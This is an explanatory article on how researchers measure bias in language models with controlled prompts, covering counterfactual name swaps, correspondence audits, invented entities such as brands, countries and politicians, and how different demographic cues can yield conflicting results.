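# Measuring bias in language model text with controlled prompts about hypothetical entities

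## What a controlled generation study measures

A controlled generation study tests a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to see whether it writes differently about people, companies or countries that differ in a single attribute, such as gender, race or country of origin. Researchers change that attribute in the request, keep every other fact the same, and compare the texts the model writes.

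Suppose a manager asks a model for a short performance review of Claire, a warehouse supervisor who met four of her five targets, trained two new hires and sent in one safety report late. The manager then makes the same request for Daniel, changing only the name and pronoun. Claire's review praises a supportive colleague who needs to watch her deadlines. Daniel's describes a dependable leader and mentions the late report in passing.

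One such pair shows very little, because two reviews of Claire might have differed just as much. A model responds to a prompt, the text a user sends it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and one is then picked at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The temperature setting controls how often less likely tokens are picked. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the candidates for the next word are "warm" at 0.6, "firm" at 0.3 and "brisk" at 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 shifts them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At ordinary settings, the same prompt therefore produces a different review on most tries, so researchers have to run it many times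 with each name and compare averages.

### Bias as a counterfactual difference

Bias has a narrow meaning in this method. It is the average change in a model's output when only the attribute changes, in a task where the attribute should not matter. Three more terms make this usable. The entity is whoever or whatever the prompt is about, here Claire or Daniel. The cue is the wording that conveys the attribute, here a first name and a pronoun. The outcome measure is the rule that turns each output into a number or category, for instance the share of favourable sentences in the review. Then:

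bias = average, over the tasks in the study, of (mean outcome with cue A − mean outcome with cue B)

The difference is counterfactual because it compares what the model wrote with what it would have written if the supervisor had been a man. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. The conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone of the responses must have nearly the same probabilities under both prompts, though the wording may vary. An average difference of zero does not guarantee this, because a bias toward women in reviews of nurses can cancel out an equal bias toward men in reviews of engineers.

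Saying that a difference "should not matter" is a value judgement, which statistics cannot settle. In some cases the judgement is easy. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that sort emergency patients by urgency, swapped each patient's gender and name and held the complaint, vital signs, history, medications and allergies constant. It left out pregnancy and complaints such as ovarian or prostate trouble, where the swap would make no clinical sense. In other cases people disagree. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them reward a model for ignoring group differences altogether. They object that some differences should count, such as the American military draft applying only to men. They also point out that one well-known benchmark assumes people should be equally willing to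 date someone of any age or gender. This is a good objection to treating every gap as bias. It does little to weaken the case of Claire and Daniel, but it does mean that researchers have to defend their choice of task.

Controlled generation studies don't measure accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that Claude described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women, which is even-handed but false. Accuracy can also differ between groups, and *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) uses "capability fairness" to mean performance that is equal, or justifiably different, across groups. These studies don't measure stated opinions either. A model can answer "no" when asked whether women make worse supervisors and still write Claire the cooler review, and the study measures only the review.

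*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, shows how controlled prompts can separate a model's bias from real differences between groups. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants if only a 5 counted as success, but White applicants did better if a 4 was enough. Neither result shows whether the model was biased, since the groups may have differed in their qualifications. So the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, the pronouns and other details that could reveal race or gender, so every group had the same qualifications. Across eight models, the invented women received moderately higher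 ratings than the invented men, and the invented Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally received higher ratings than the White ones.

Gaebler and colleagues also explain why a measured effect of zero would not rule out bias. A model that ignores names would pass their test but could still penalise a group based on the rest of the file. The models could infer applicants' race and gender quite accurately even from files without names or pronouns.

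*It's How You Ask* (2026) observes that most bias studies examine how models depict people and neglect whether models perform differently for different users. The review example has the same limit, because it identifies Claire, the subject of the review, but not the manager who asks for it.

### The correspondence audit

Economists developed the core of this design long before it was applied to language models. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, building on earlier tests of this kind in the United Kingdom. Comparing the careers of real Black and White workers had not resolved whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not. Other studies sent matched pairs of actors to interviews,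 but the actors in a pair still differed from each other, and they knew what the study was for. With fictitious résumés, researchers can change the name and keep everything else the same.

The researchers used Massachusetts birth certificates to find first names far more common among one race than the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that were distinctive in the records but that people didn't strongly associate with one race. For each job advertisement, they typically picked two stronger and two weaker résumés. They randomly assigned an African-American-sounding name to one résumé in each pair and a White-sounding name to the other, then counted the employers who called or e-mailed to offer an interview.

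Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American-sounding names. The researchers estimated that a White-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight extra years of experience would. They had assigned the names at random, so differences in the rest of the résumé could not explain the gap.

The experiment also illustrates the basic vocabulary of design. A factor is something the researcher varies, a level is one of its values, and a cell is one combination of levels. Here the racial association of the name is one factor and the quality of the résumé another. With two levels each, they make four cells:

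| Callback rate (résumés sent) | Weaker résumé | Stronger résumé |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name | 8.50% (1,212) | 10.79% (1,223) |
| African-American-sounding name | 6.19% (1,212) | 6.70% (1,223) |

A better résumé helped applicants with White-sounding names by 2.29 percentage points and the others by 0.51, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. A study that varied only the name would not have detected this difference.

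Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged several limitations. A callback is a crude outcome because it is not a job offer or a wage. Some employers may not notice a name or infer race from it, and people with distinctive names do not represent everyone of their race. Newspaper advertisements are only one way of finding work. The doubts about the outcome and the cue apply equally to Claire and Daniel.

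### When the subject is a model

An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés and relied on randomisation to average out the differences between them over more than 1,300 advertisements. A model has no memory of earlier requests if each one starts a new conversation, so researchers can repeatedly give it the identical case under every name on their list.

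Controlled generation studies can run on a much larger scale than labour economists could manage. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which traces name-based audits of models back to the résumé experiments, cites one audit of hiring and salary advice that used 750,000 prompts. In a smaller study, *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder varied: two genders, six origins, three names for each pairing of gender and origin, two levels of university prestige and three university countries. This gave 2 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 216 cells, each repeated 25 times, for a total of 5,400 requests per model. One such run, on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, took a little over an hour, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan needed most of a year to send nearly 5,000 résumés.

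The résumé study sampled over a thousand employers, so its results could describe a labour market. Sending 5,400 requests to one model, however quickly, measures only that model, with one set of names and one wording. The requests give a very precise estimate of its average behaviour in that setting but provide no information about other models.

Researchers also don't fully control the model they test. Facchini set the temperature to 0.7 wherever the provider allowed it, but Claude accepted no temperature setting. Providers also change and retire models when they choose, so a finding about a commercial model needs a date. Of the four models in Facchini's first round, in September 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same identifier a year later, and its pattern of preferences had shifted. Its premium for graduates of elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard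 deviations, and a premium of 0.30 for French names disappeared. The evidence is stronger for a shift in the overall pattern than for any one of these changes, none of which passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names as the sample.

### Templates and natural text

Researchers usually hold everything but the cue constant by writing a template, a fixed text with a slot for the cue or the entity's name. Two early studies applied templates to generated text. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, replaced "XYZ" in openings such as "XYZ worked as" with different groups. Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, swapped names, occupations and countries.

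In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) took their prompts from English Wikipedia instead of hand-picking them. They worried that hand-picked prompts would misrepresent how much bias a model shows on more natural text, and might bring out only the biases the prompt writers had in mind. They collected 23,679 sentence openings, each six to nine words long, covering 43 groups under the headings of profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. Models completed the sentences, and software scored the results for sentiment, toxicity and other qualities.

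The prompts come from Wikipedia sentences, so they differ in more than gender. One of the prompts for men reads "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who", and one for women reads "It wasn't until 1962 that Alice Faye". The first leads naturally to a summary of a career and the second to an event in 1962. Quinn and Faye are also real people, and a model may have learned a good deal about them. Dhamala and colleagues used only actors in the gender set so that profession would not affect the comparison. They found negative sentiment in 6.9% of the texts about men and 4.7% of those about women, but many things besides gender could have produced the gap. They also compared the models' completions with the original Wikipedia sentences, which helps show whether a model is worse than Wikipedia but cannot isolate the effect of gender.

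Demir and colleagues also argue that BOLD mixes bias with the effect of the name itself because it scores each text alone. This is a little harsh, since Dhamala and colleagues replaced people's names with "Person" before scoring, which at least kept the names from directly affecting the scores. The mismatched openings are a more serious problem. BOLD was influential but is now dated, because the models it tested, including GPT-2 and BERT, completed fragments of text and did not carry out requests as a chatbot does.

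### Two kinds of harm

People care about these differences because they might harm someone. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses a distinction between allocational and representational harm from 2017 work by Barocas and others and by Crawford. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system shows a group in a less favourable light, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. If Claire's review relies on a stereotype about women, that may be a representational harm, and if she loses a promotion because of it, that is an allocational harm.

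Researchers often cite one harm as their motivation and measure something else. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

Positive text can also involve representational harm. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, count flattering generalisations as stereotypes, so a glowing review can still contain one. They also distinguish what a system does from the harm, which is an effect in the world. A controlled generation study observes what the system does.

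### Ratings in place of text

Many studies of this family record only a rating or a choice and never analyse free text, despite the method's name. Gaebler and colleagues asked each model for a written summary of the candidate but ran their main analysis on the overall score from 1 to 5. Facchini recorded a yes-or-no answer and a sum in euros. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about job, loan and medical cases that differed only in the name, and collected ratings and rankings.

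A numeric rating can be analyzed without further interpretation, but Claire and Daniel could both get a 4 and still receive very different reviews. Demir and colleagues have evidence that results from forced choices and open-ended text can differ. They trained one model to assign similar probabilities to each next token whichever group the prompt named. It did well on benchmarks that force a choice but much worse in open-ended answers, where it inserted short demographic phrases into otherwise similar texts, and the texts for different groups diverged as they went on.

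## Why researchers invent the entities

Suppose an analyst gives a model the same three facts about two real airlines and asks for a short assessment of each. If one assessment is more negative, the model may be biased against that airline's home country. It may also have learned in training that the airline nearly went bankrupt, which would justify the negative assessment. The analyst can't tell which explanation is right from the two assessments alone.

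Researchers invent hypothetical entities for the study so that the model can have no stored facts about them. The prompt then contains all the evidence. If two invented airlines have the same routes, debts and safety record, stored facts about either one cannot explain a difference between the model's assessments.

Inventing entities also lets researchers set the attribute themselves, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with their fictitious résumés. Political scientists invent candidates and countries (such as Malaguay) for the same reason. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* that it is hard to find two real countries that differ in only one respect.

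It might seem enough to supply the facts about a real entity and trust the model to use only those. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, give a reason for doubt. They built two versions of a collection of more than 6,000 encyclopedia-style pages. One version used real names, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Toronto, and the other used invented ones, such as Caleb Ardent and Metrovale. The sentences and the links between facts were otherwise the same. Models then answered questions that required combining facts from several pages, and the researchers calculated:

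knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

Letting the models consult the pages narrowed this gap in some settings but did not close it. The experiment measured accuracy, not bias, but it suggests that stored facts affect answers even when the prompt supplies the information.

### What makes a good hypothetical entity

A model being tested must not already know the entity. In *Incumbent Advantage*, a study of how models recommend skincare products, Chu and Hou (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini propose 30 invented brand names for each of four product types. They removed names with more than 100 Google results, then asked all three models in the study about the rest and removed any name for which a model showed specific product knowledge. This left nine names per product type, including SunGuardia and PureGlow Essence. Asking the models is the most direct check,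 though a model may have learned something about a name that it doesn't mention when asked. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the three models tested, so it helped screen names it had generated.

The entity must also be plausible. Gu and colleagues gave people names that sound like people and cities names that sound like cities. They also kept related names consistent, so when Toronto became Metrovale, its university became the University of Metrovale. Plausibility also depends on the scenario. Brutger and colleagues give the example of a country trying to acquire nuclear weapons. Russia would be a poor choice because it already has them, and Canada would be a poor choice because few people would believe it was seeking them.

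Finally, the entity must fit every template equally well. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted politicians' names into sentences from European news reports. They kept only sentences that stayed grammatical and raised no factual conflict with any of the names. A sentence containing "US President Donald Trump" fails this check because replacing his name with another politician's would usually make it false. They also wrote a male and a female version of each sentence so that the pronouns would match.

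It would be simpler to write "Company X" than to invent a name, but a blank label can change the task. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers replaced names with numbered codes, so "London" became something like "location 1". Models did much worse on a task that required combining information from several sources. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, all five models held steady or improved, perhaps because the real names had been triggering false associations. A blank label can also lead people, at least, to guess which entity is meant. In *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments*, about 20% of respondents across five countries had specific countries in mind, even though the researchers had encouraged them to think in the abstract.

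Replacing a real name with a realistic invented one can also change how well a model performs. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), which tests whether models recognize mock politeness, renamed the characters in 508 multiple-choice questions but kept the dialogue, ranks and relationships. Four of the five models lost an average of 3.5 to 9.7 points of accuracy. The effect is less predictable with ordinary personal names. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), switching from invented names to common real ones raised factual recall for some models and languages and lowered it for others.

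### One real brand against nine invented ones

Chu and Hou's main experiment shows how much a known name can matter when the facts in the prompt are equal. They gave each model a list of ten products of the same type, such as moisturisers. All ten had the same active ingredients, volume and price, and each had a 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. Only the name and a short neutral description differed. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe or Paula's Choice, and the other nine had invented ones. The model had to recommend one product to a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin.

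A model with no brand preference would pick the real brand about 10% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash picked it in all 670 valid trials, in both English and Chinese.

Chu and Hou then put the real brand against a single invented rival. When the rival had clearly better specifications, the models chose the real brand in only about 3% of trials. The researchers checked the reasons the models gave for 21 of these choices and found no product features that were not in the prompt. They concede that this does not rule out a hidden influence from memory.

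Chu and Hou next improved the rival in small steps. In the rating experiment, it won 6.0% of the trials with identical specifications and 64.3% with the smallest rating advantage they tried. A straight line between those two results crosses 50% at an advantage of 0.075 stars, less than the gap between ratings of 4.3 and 4.4. They conclude that the real brand's lead is fragile.

The 0.075-star threshold is an average across the three models and does not hold for all of them. At the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand beat the real one in 92% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but in only 22% with Claude. Claude's figure levelled off at 42.5% as the advantage grew, so a better rating alone never made Claude choose the invented brand more often than the real one.

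### How brand can decide every tie and explain 1.2% of the variance

In a further experiment with 14,395 valid trials, Chu and Hou varied brand, product quality and position in the list, and asked the models to rank ten products. They then split up the variance, a measure of how widely the ranks spread around their average, according to the factor that accounted for it. Quality accounted for 82.4%, list position for 6.5% and brand for only 1.2%. This seems hard to square with 670 wins out of 670, but the average ranks explain it:

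| Average rank (1 is best) | High quality | Medium quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real brand | 1.00 | 1.50 | 9.61 |
| Invented brand | 1.00 | 5.62 | 9.98 |

Going from high to low quality lowers a product's rank by almost nine places, whatever its brand. A real brand name raises the rank by about four places at medium quality, where quality doesn't settle the order, but by less than half a place at low quality and not at all at high quality. Most of the spread in the ranks comes from products that are plainly good or plainly bad.

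The share of variance that a factor explains therefore depends on which cases researchers include. If Chu and Hou had made every product medium quality, brand would have explained far more of the variance. Shoppers often choose between near-identical products, so the 670 trials are a better guide for them than the 1.2%.

The models may be avoiding names they have never seen rather than favouring CeraVe. Chu and Hou reply that only a large quality advantage would overcome a strong aversion to unknown names, whereas a small advantage was enough. When they repeated the experiment with USB cables and batteries, invented brands with the smallest rating advantage beat Duracell in 67.3% of trials but beat Anker, a maker of cables and chargers, in only 43.4%. A uniform penalty on unknown names would not predict this difference. Their reply is evidence against a strong, uniform penalty, but it doesn't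 rule out a mild one, which would also decide ties and disappear once quality differed.

A researcher who wants to isolate an attribute should therefore compare two invented entities. The real brand in this experiment comes with fame, a product history and everything customers have written about it, and Chu and Hou acknowledge that they measured the combined effect. Two invented brands, one described as French and the other as Korean, would be equally unfamiliar.

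### Invented countries with familiar sounds

Two names can be equally unfamiliar and still suggest different things. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested this with countries, using 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries, with slots for the names. In one, a military aircraft from the first country enters the airspace of the second, which shoots it down and kills the crew. One side blames a navigation error and the other calls the intrusion deliberate. The model must say which country acted more justifiably.

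The design guards against several false signals. The researchers used two versions of each type of scenario, one with the first-named country as the aggressor and one with it as the defender, so a model could not appear to favour a country merely by siding with defenders. They also swapped the order of the two countries and averaged the results. Finally, they asked about every scenario twice, once to find which country acted more justifiably and once to find which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should name China the first time and its opponent the second, while one that leans towards answer A will give the same letter both times.

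For their main results, Bladon and Bent kept only 31 of the 79 scenarios, those in which preferences reversed as they should in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. Lowering the threshold to 50% kept all but four scenarios and did not change the direction of the effects.

The researchers scored preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's. Zero means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The largest effect appeared in Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The base version, which had only learned to predict text, scored −0.15 on favouring China, which is indistinguishable from neutral. The chat version, which Alibaba had trained further to answer users, scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1. Among models from seven developers, this further training moved six in the direction one would expect from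 the developer's home country. With only seven cases, that count alone could be due to chance.

To check whether Qwen was only repeating what it had learned about China's conduct, Bladon and Bent ran the test again with eight invented countries. Four had names that suggested a language: Zhaodong (Chinese), Bretherland (English), Al-Nuriyah (Arabic) and Korvachev (Slavic). The other four, including Terluna and Voskara, were meant to suggest none. Qwen rated Zhaodong highest, at +0.88 (odds of about 2.4 to 1 in favor), and Bretherland lowest, at −1.03 (about 2.8 to 1 against). Mistral 7B, from a French company, rated Bretherland highest and Zhaodong well below neutral.

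Inventing an entity therefore removes stored facts about it but keeps any associations with the sound of its name. The size of the effect is less certain, because each language had only one name, and something peculiar to "Bretherland" could have lowered its score. Zhaodong is also a real city in north-eastern China, which a web search like Chu and Hou's would have revealed. Mistral's reversal is the weaker half of the evidence, because in the main English test the model put only about 9% of its probability on either answer letter, so its score reflects a small part of what it was likely to write.

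All the models in the study were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and much larger commercial models may behave differently. Claude translated the scenarios into French and Chinese, and its phrasing may have affected some models more than others. That possibility casts more doubt on the comparisons between languages than on the ranking of the invented names.

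Asking a model to make up the names does not solve the problem. In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025), Claude named invented languages, and its choices followed the alphabet the researchers had picked. Languages in the Latin alphabet got names that sounded like fantasy fiction, such as Althar. Names for languages in Cyrillic tended to sound Slavic or Central Asian, like Krylovik, and names for those in Greek script had Greek-looking roots. It is safer to use several names for each level of the attribute and check that the result does not depend on any one of them.

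### Replacing politicians with invented people

Elbouanani and colleagues used invented names to find out how much of a model's reaction to politicians comes from their politics. They put the names of 1,319 real politicians into 450 sentences and asked seven models, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral towards the person. For a given sentence, such as one describing someone who "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", the answer should be the same for any name.

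They measured how far the answers varied with entropy. For one sentence,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

where the three p's are the shares of names that received each label, and a share of zero adds nothing. If every name gets "positive", H is 0. It is largest when the names split evenly among the three labels. Averaging H over the sentences gives the model's inconsistency.

Every model was inconsistent in every language. The models generally rated sentences more favourably when they contained the names of left-wing and centrist politicians, and less favourably when they contained the names of right-wing and far-right ones. The researchers then had GPT-4 invent a counterpart for each politician with the same gender, birth year and country. When these names replaced the real ones, the political pattern largely disappeared, inconsistency fell, and in most cases accuracy rose slightly.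 Someone who uses a model to classify news coverage could therefore also reduce this bias by replacing the names first.

Some differences remained with the invented names. Women's names averaged +0.03 in sentiment and men's −0.01, and Russian and other non-Western names scored lower. The researchers had matched the invented names to the originals by gender and country, so the names still indicated both. They also had not checked whether any of the new first names or surnames had political associations.

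### When a real entity is the better choice

Some questions are about a particular real entity and can't be studied with an invented one. A regulator who wants to know whether chatbots steer shoppers towards CeraVe has to test CeraVe. The chatbots' knowledge of the brand is part of what the regulator needs to measure, whereas a study of gender or nationality would try to exclude such knowledge.

A politician's fame can also contribute to the effect of an endorsement. Brutger and colleagues asked Americans about an immigration policy and varied which politician had endorsed it. An endorsement from the opposing party had a larger effect when it came from Donald Trump or Joe Biden than when it came from an invented politician called Stephen Smith, while little-known real senators had about the same effect as Smith. In a separate experiment on support for a nuclear strike, the main result did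 not differ significantly whether the target was Syria, Bolivia, the invented country of Malaguay or an unnamed country. These findings are reassuring about invented actors in general, but they come from people, and a language model may have stored facts even about an obscure senator.

Real names also work when the text determines the correct answer. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) reports an audit that produced 1.9 billion data points. One of its test sentences describes a country whose funding claims collapse when its partners ask for proof. The country is not credible in that sentence whether it is Sweden or Algeria, so a model that changes its answer with the name has made a mistake, whatever information it has about the two countries. Open-ended writing tasks, such as writing a performance review, still depend on invented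 people because they have no single correct answer to check against.

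## How a prompt signals one attribute and what else it signals

Suppose a model writes cooler performance reviews for invented supervisors called Lakisha and Jamal than for ones called Emily and Greg, although the facts in the prompts are identical. A researcher who concludes that the model responds to race makes three assumptions:

1. The model reads the names as signs of race.
2. The names tell the model nothing else that affects the review, such as a person's age or social class.
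3. Other cues for race, such as an explicit label or a dialect, would produce the same gap.

If the model doesn't link the names to race, something else about the names caused the gap. If the names also suggest a poor childhood, the model may be responding to class. If an explicit race label produces no gap, the finding applies to names, not to race in general.

Using invented supervisors makes it harder to ensure that their names convey only race, because the model has little else from which to infer their age, schooling or background.

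### Information equivalence

Political scientists ran into this problem with human readers. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a scenario information equivalent if both leave a reader with the same beliefs about its background features, meaning those that the attribute under study does not itself affect. For every reader i,

Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0)

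where Z is the version of the text and B stands for the reader's beliefs about the background. Assigning the versions at random does not guarantee this. It makes the two groups of readers alike on average, but it has no influence on what each text leads them to assume.

Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans about an unnamed country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. In the simplest version, people who read "democracy" were also more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly White and Christian, and an ally of the United States. These guesses were sensible, since real democracies tend to have these features, but the label had changed respondents' beliefs about much more than the type of government. The researchers call questions about these other features placebo tests, because the answers should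 not differ if the label conveys only what the researcher intended. They asked what the country had been like ten years earlier so that respondents would not treat its wealth or alliances as results of democracy.

They also tried three remedies. Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract did nothing. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength evened out beliefs about those features and closely related ones, but left large differences in beliefs about its region, wealth and religion. The best remedy was a story in which chance decided whether a fragile democracy survived. An officer shot at the president. In one version the president died and the army took over, and in the other the president lived and the country stayed democratic.

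No comparable story works for names, because it is hard to imagine an accident that decides someone's race. In a separate experiment, Dafoe and colleagues called a welfare applicant either Emily or Latoya. When they added an assessment of her quality as a worker, most of the other beliefs they asked about became similar for the two names, but beliefs about whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child still differed.

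Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment may have the same weakness. A larger experiment by Deming and colleagues in 2016 found almost no difference in callbacks by race. In *Greg vs. Jamal*, a post on the research methods blog Data Colada, Simonsohn (2016) suggested that the names could explain why. He thought the Black names in the older study, such as Jamal, Leroy and Rasheed, suggested a poorer background than those in the newer one, such as Malik, Darius and Andre. He asked 202 people to compare pairs of names, one from each study, and they agreed with him more strongly than he had expected. Another 201 people judged the newer names somewhat less distinctively Black than the older ones, but still far more distinctively Black than a set of control names.

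Simonsohn tentatively concludes that the original callback gap is as consistent with discrimination by class as by race. The two experiments differed in many ways, and a programming error in the newer one made its Black and Hispanic résumés indistinguishable, so a preference for Hispanic applicants could have hidden a penalty for Black ones. He also compared Black names only with each other, because he worried that people would not admit to thinking that White names sounded higher-class. His evidence shows that Black names do not all signal the same thing, but it does not establish how much of the original gap was due to class.

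### Four cues for the same group

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different cues lead to the same conclusions. They sent 14.8 million prompts to three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two much smaller open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In each prompt, a user asked whether to seek medical care for a symptom, what starting salary to request or whether the way they had been treated was illegal. The model had to answer yes or no, or give a dollar amount. The researchers chose cases in which the user's race and gender should not affect the answer.

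They signalled race in four ways:

- **First name:** a short memory note before the question gave the user's name, such as Tyrone.
- **Explicit label:** a similar note described the user as, for example, a Black male.
- **Dialect:** another model rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked every component of the translations.
- **Earlier conversation:** the prompt began with a real exchange between a chatbot and a Black or White American.

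The first names came from three published lists, with 50 names for each combination of race and gender. Many of them suggest age or foreign birth as well as race, and a model could respond to those signals. The Black women's names on one list include Hattie, Minnie and Mamie, which sound old-fashioned to most Americans. On another list, the Black men's names include Mamadou and Ibrahima, which are common in West Africa, and the White men's names include Kacper and Patryk, which are Polish.

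For every question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far a cue moved the answer:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without any cue

They then correlated the shifts from different cues. A correlation of 1 means the questions most affected by one cue are also the most affected by the other, in the same proportions, and 0 means there is no such relationship. For the same racial group, the three name lists correlated with each other at about 0.99. Names and explicit labels correlated at about 0.84, and earlier conversations correlated with the other cues at about 0.7. Dialect correlated with the other cues at only about 0.49.

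When prompts signalled race with the same type of cue, the shifts in answers for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98. Shifts for the same group under different types of cue correlated at about 0.66. The type of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than which race it signalled.

These correlations are weak evidence that the lists of names signal race equally well. The shifts for Black names correlated with those for White names at about 0.99, as closely as the shifts for two lists of Black names did with each other. Every prompt with a name includes a memory note that the prompt without a cue lacks, and the note alone could move the answers in the same way for all names. A high correlation also doesn't rule out bias. If a model offered every Black user $1,000 less than the corresponding White user, the shifts would still correlate perfectly.

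The average answers are therefore a better guide to bias. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio of 1 meant equal treatment. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, the ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024 depending on the cue. With one cue, GPT-5.2 told Black users that the treatment was illegal about 4% less often than it told White users, and with another, about 2% more often. A researcher who used only one of these two cues would have reported a bias either against Black users or in their favour, depending on the cue.

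Such reversals occurred in eight of the nine combinations of model and task for race, and in eight of nine for gender. The researchers counted a reversal only when two cues pointed in opposite directions and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. A study with a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Random variation does not explain these results, at least for GPT-5.2, because switching cues changed its averages 5 to 18 times as much as rerunning the same prompts.

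Some of the reversals are tiny, however. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, the ratios ranged only from 0.999 to 1.018, and with so many prompts, a gap of a tenth of a percent can be enough to establish a direction. Across all the tests of race, the ratios stayed between 0.920 and 1.077. The results give strong reason to distrust small gaps measured with one cue. A gap as large as the one in the résumé experiment, where résumés with White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks, might well keep its direction with other cues.

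### Whether the model recognises the cue

Tonneau and colleagues also asked each model to infer the user's race from the prompt, with "unknown" as an option. The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue for which the model answered "Black".

| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| First name (range over three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
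| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation (range over two datasets) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Bias studies often use names to signal race, but when asked to guess race from a name, the models usually failed to connect the two. A study that finds no gap between Black and White names may therefore show only that the model did not connect the names with race. The guesses are an imperfect test, because a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what influences its advice.

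OLMo 2 never predicted "Black" from the dialect, but the dialect changed its advice more than any other model's, with ratios of 1.08 for health, 1.04 for law and 0.92 for salary. The wording of the request may have caused these gaps without any inference about race. If so, it would be wrong to attribute them to race, but people who write in this dialect would still receive different advice, which matters in practice.

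The cues also changed the prompts in ways unrelated to race. Including an earlier conversation lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to 182 or 288, depending on the dataset, and raised its reading level by about five school grades. Dialect lowered the reading level by about two-thirds of a grade. Reading level helped predict the answers for every model and task, even after the researchers controlled for race and the question.

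Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, reporting a result for each, and checking what else each cue suggests. Using many names and treating them as random effects in the regression protects against the peculiarities of any one name, but not against something the whole list shares, such as an association with poverty.

### When one attribute changes others

Even a cue that conveys exactly what the researcher intended can affect details that the prompt leaves open. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, studied persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a person with certain traits. Changing the persona's attitude to risk also changed the colour of phone case the model chose, for example between vivid tangerine and muted pewter, although the prompt did not mention colour preferences. All 13 models they tested showed similar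 shifts in unrelated choices.

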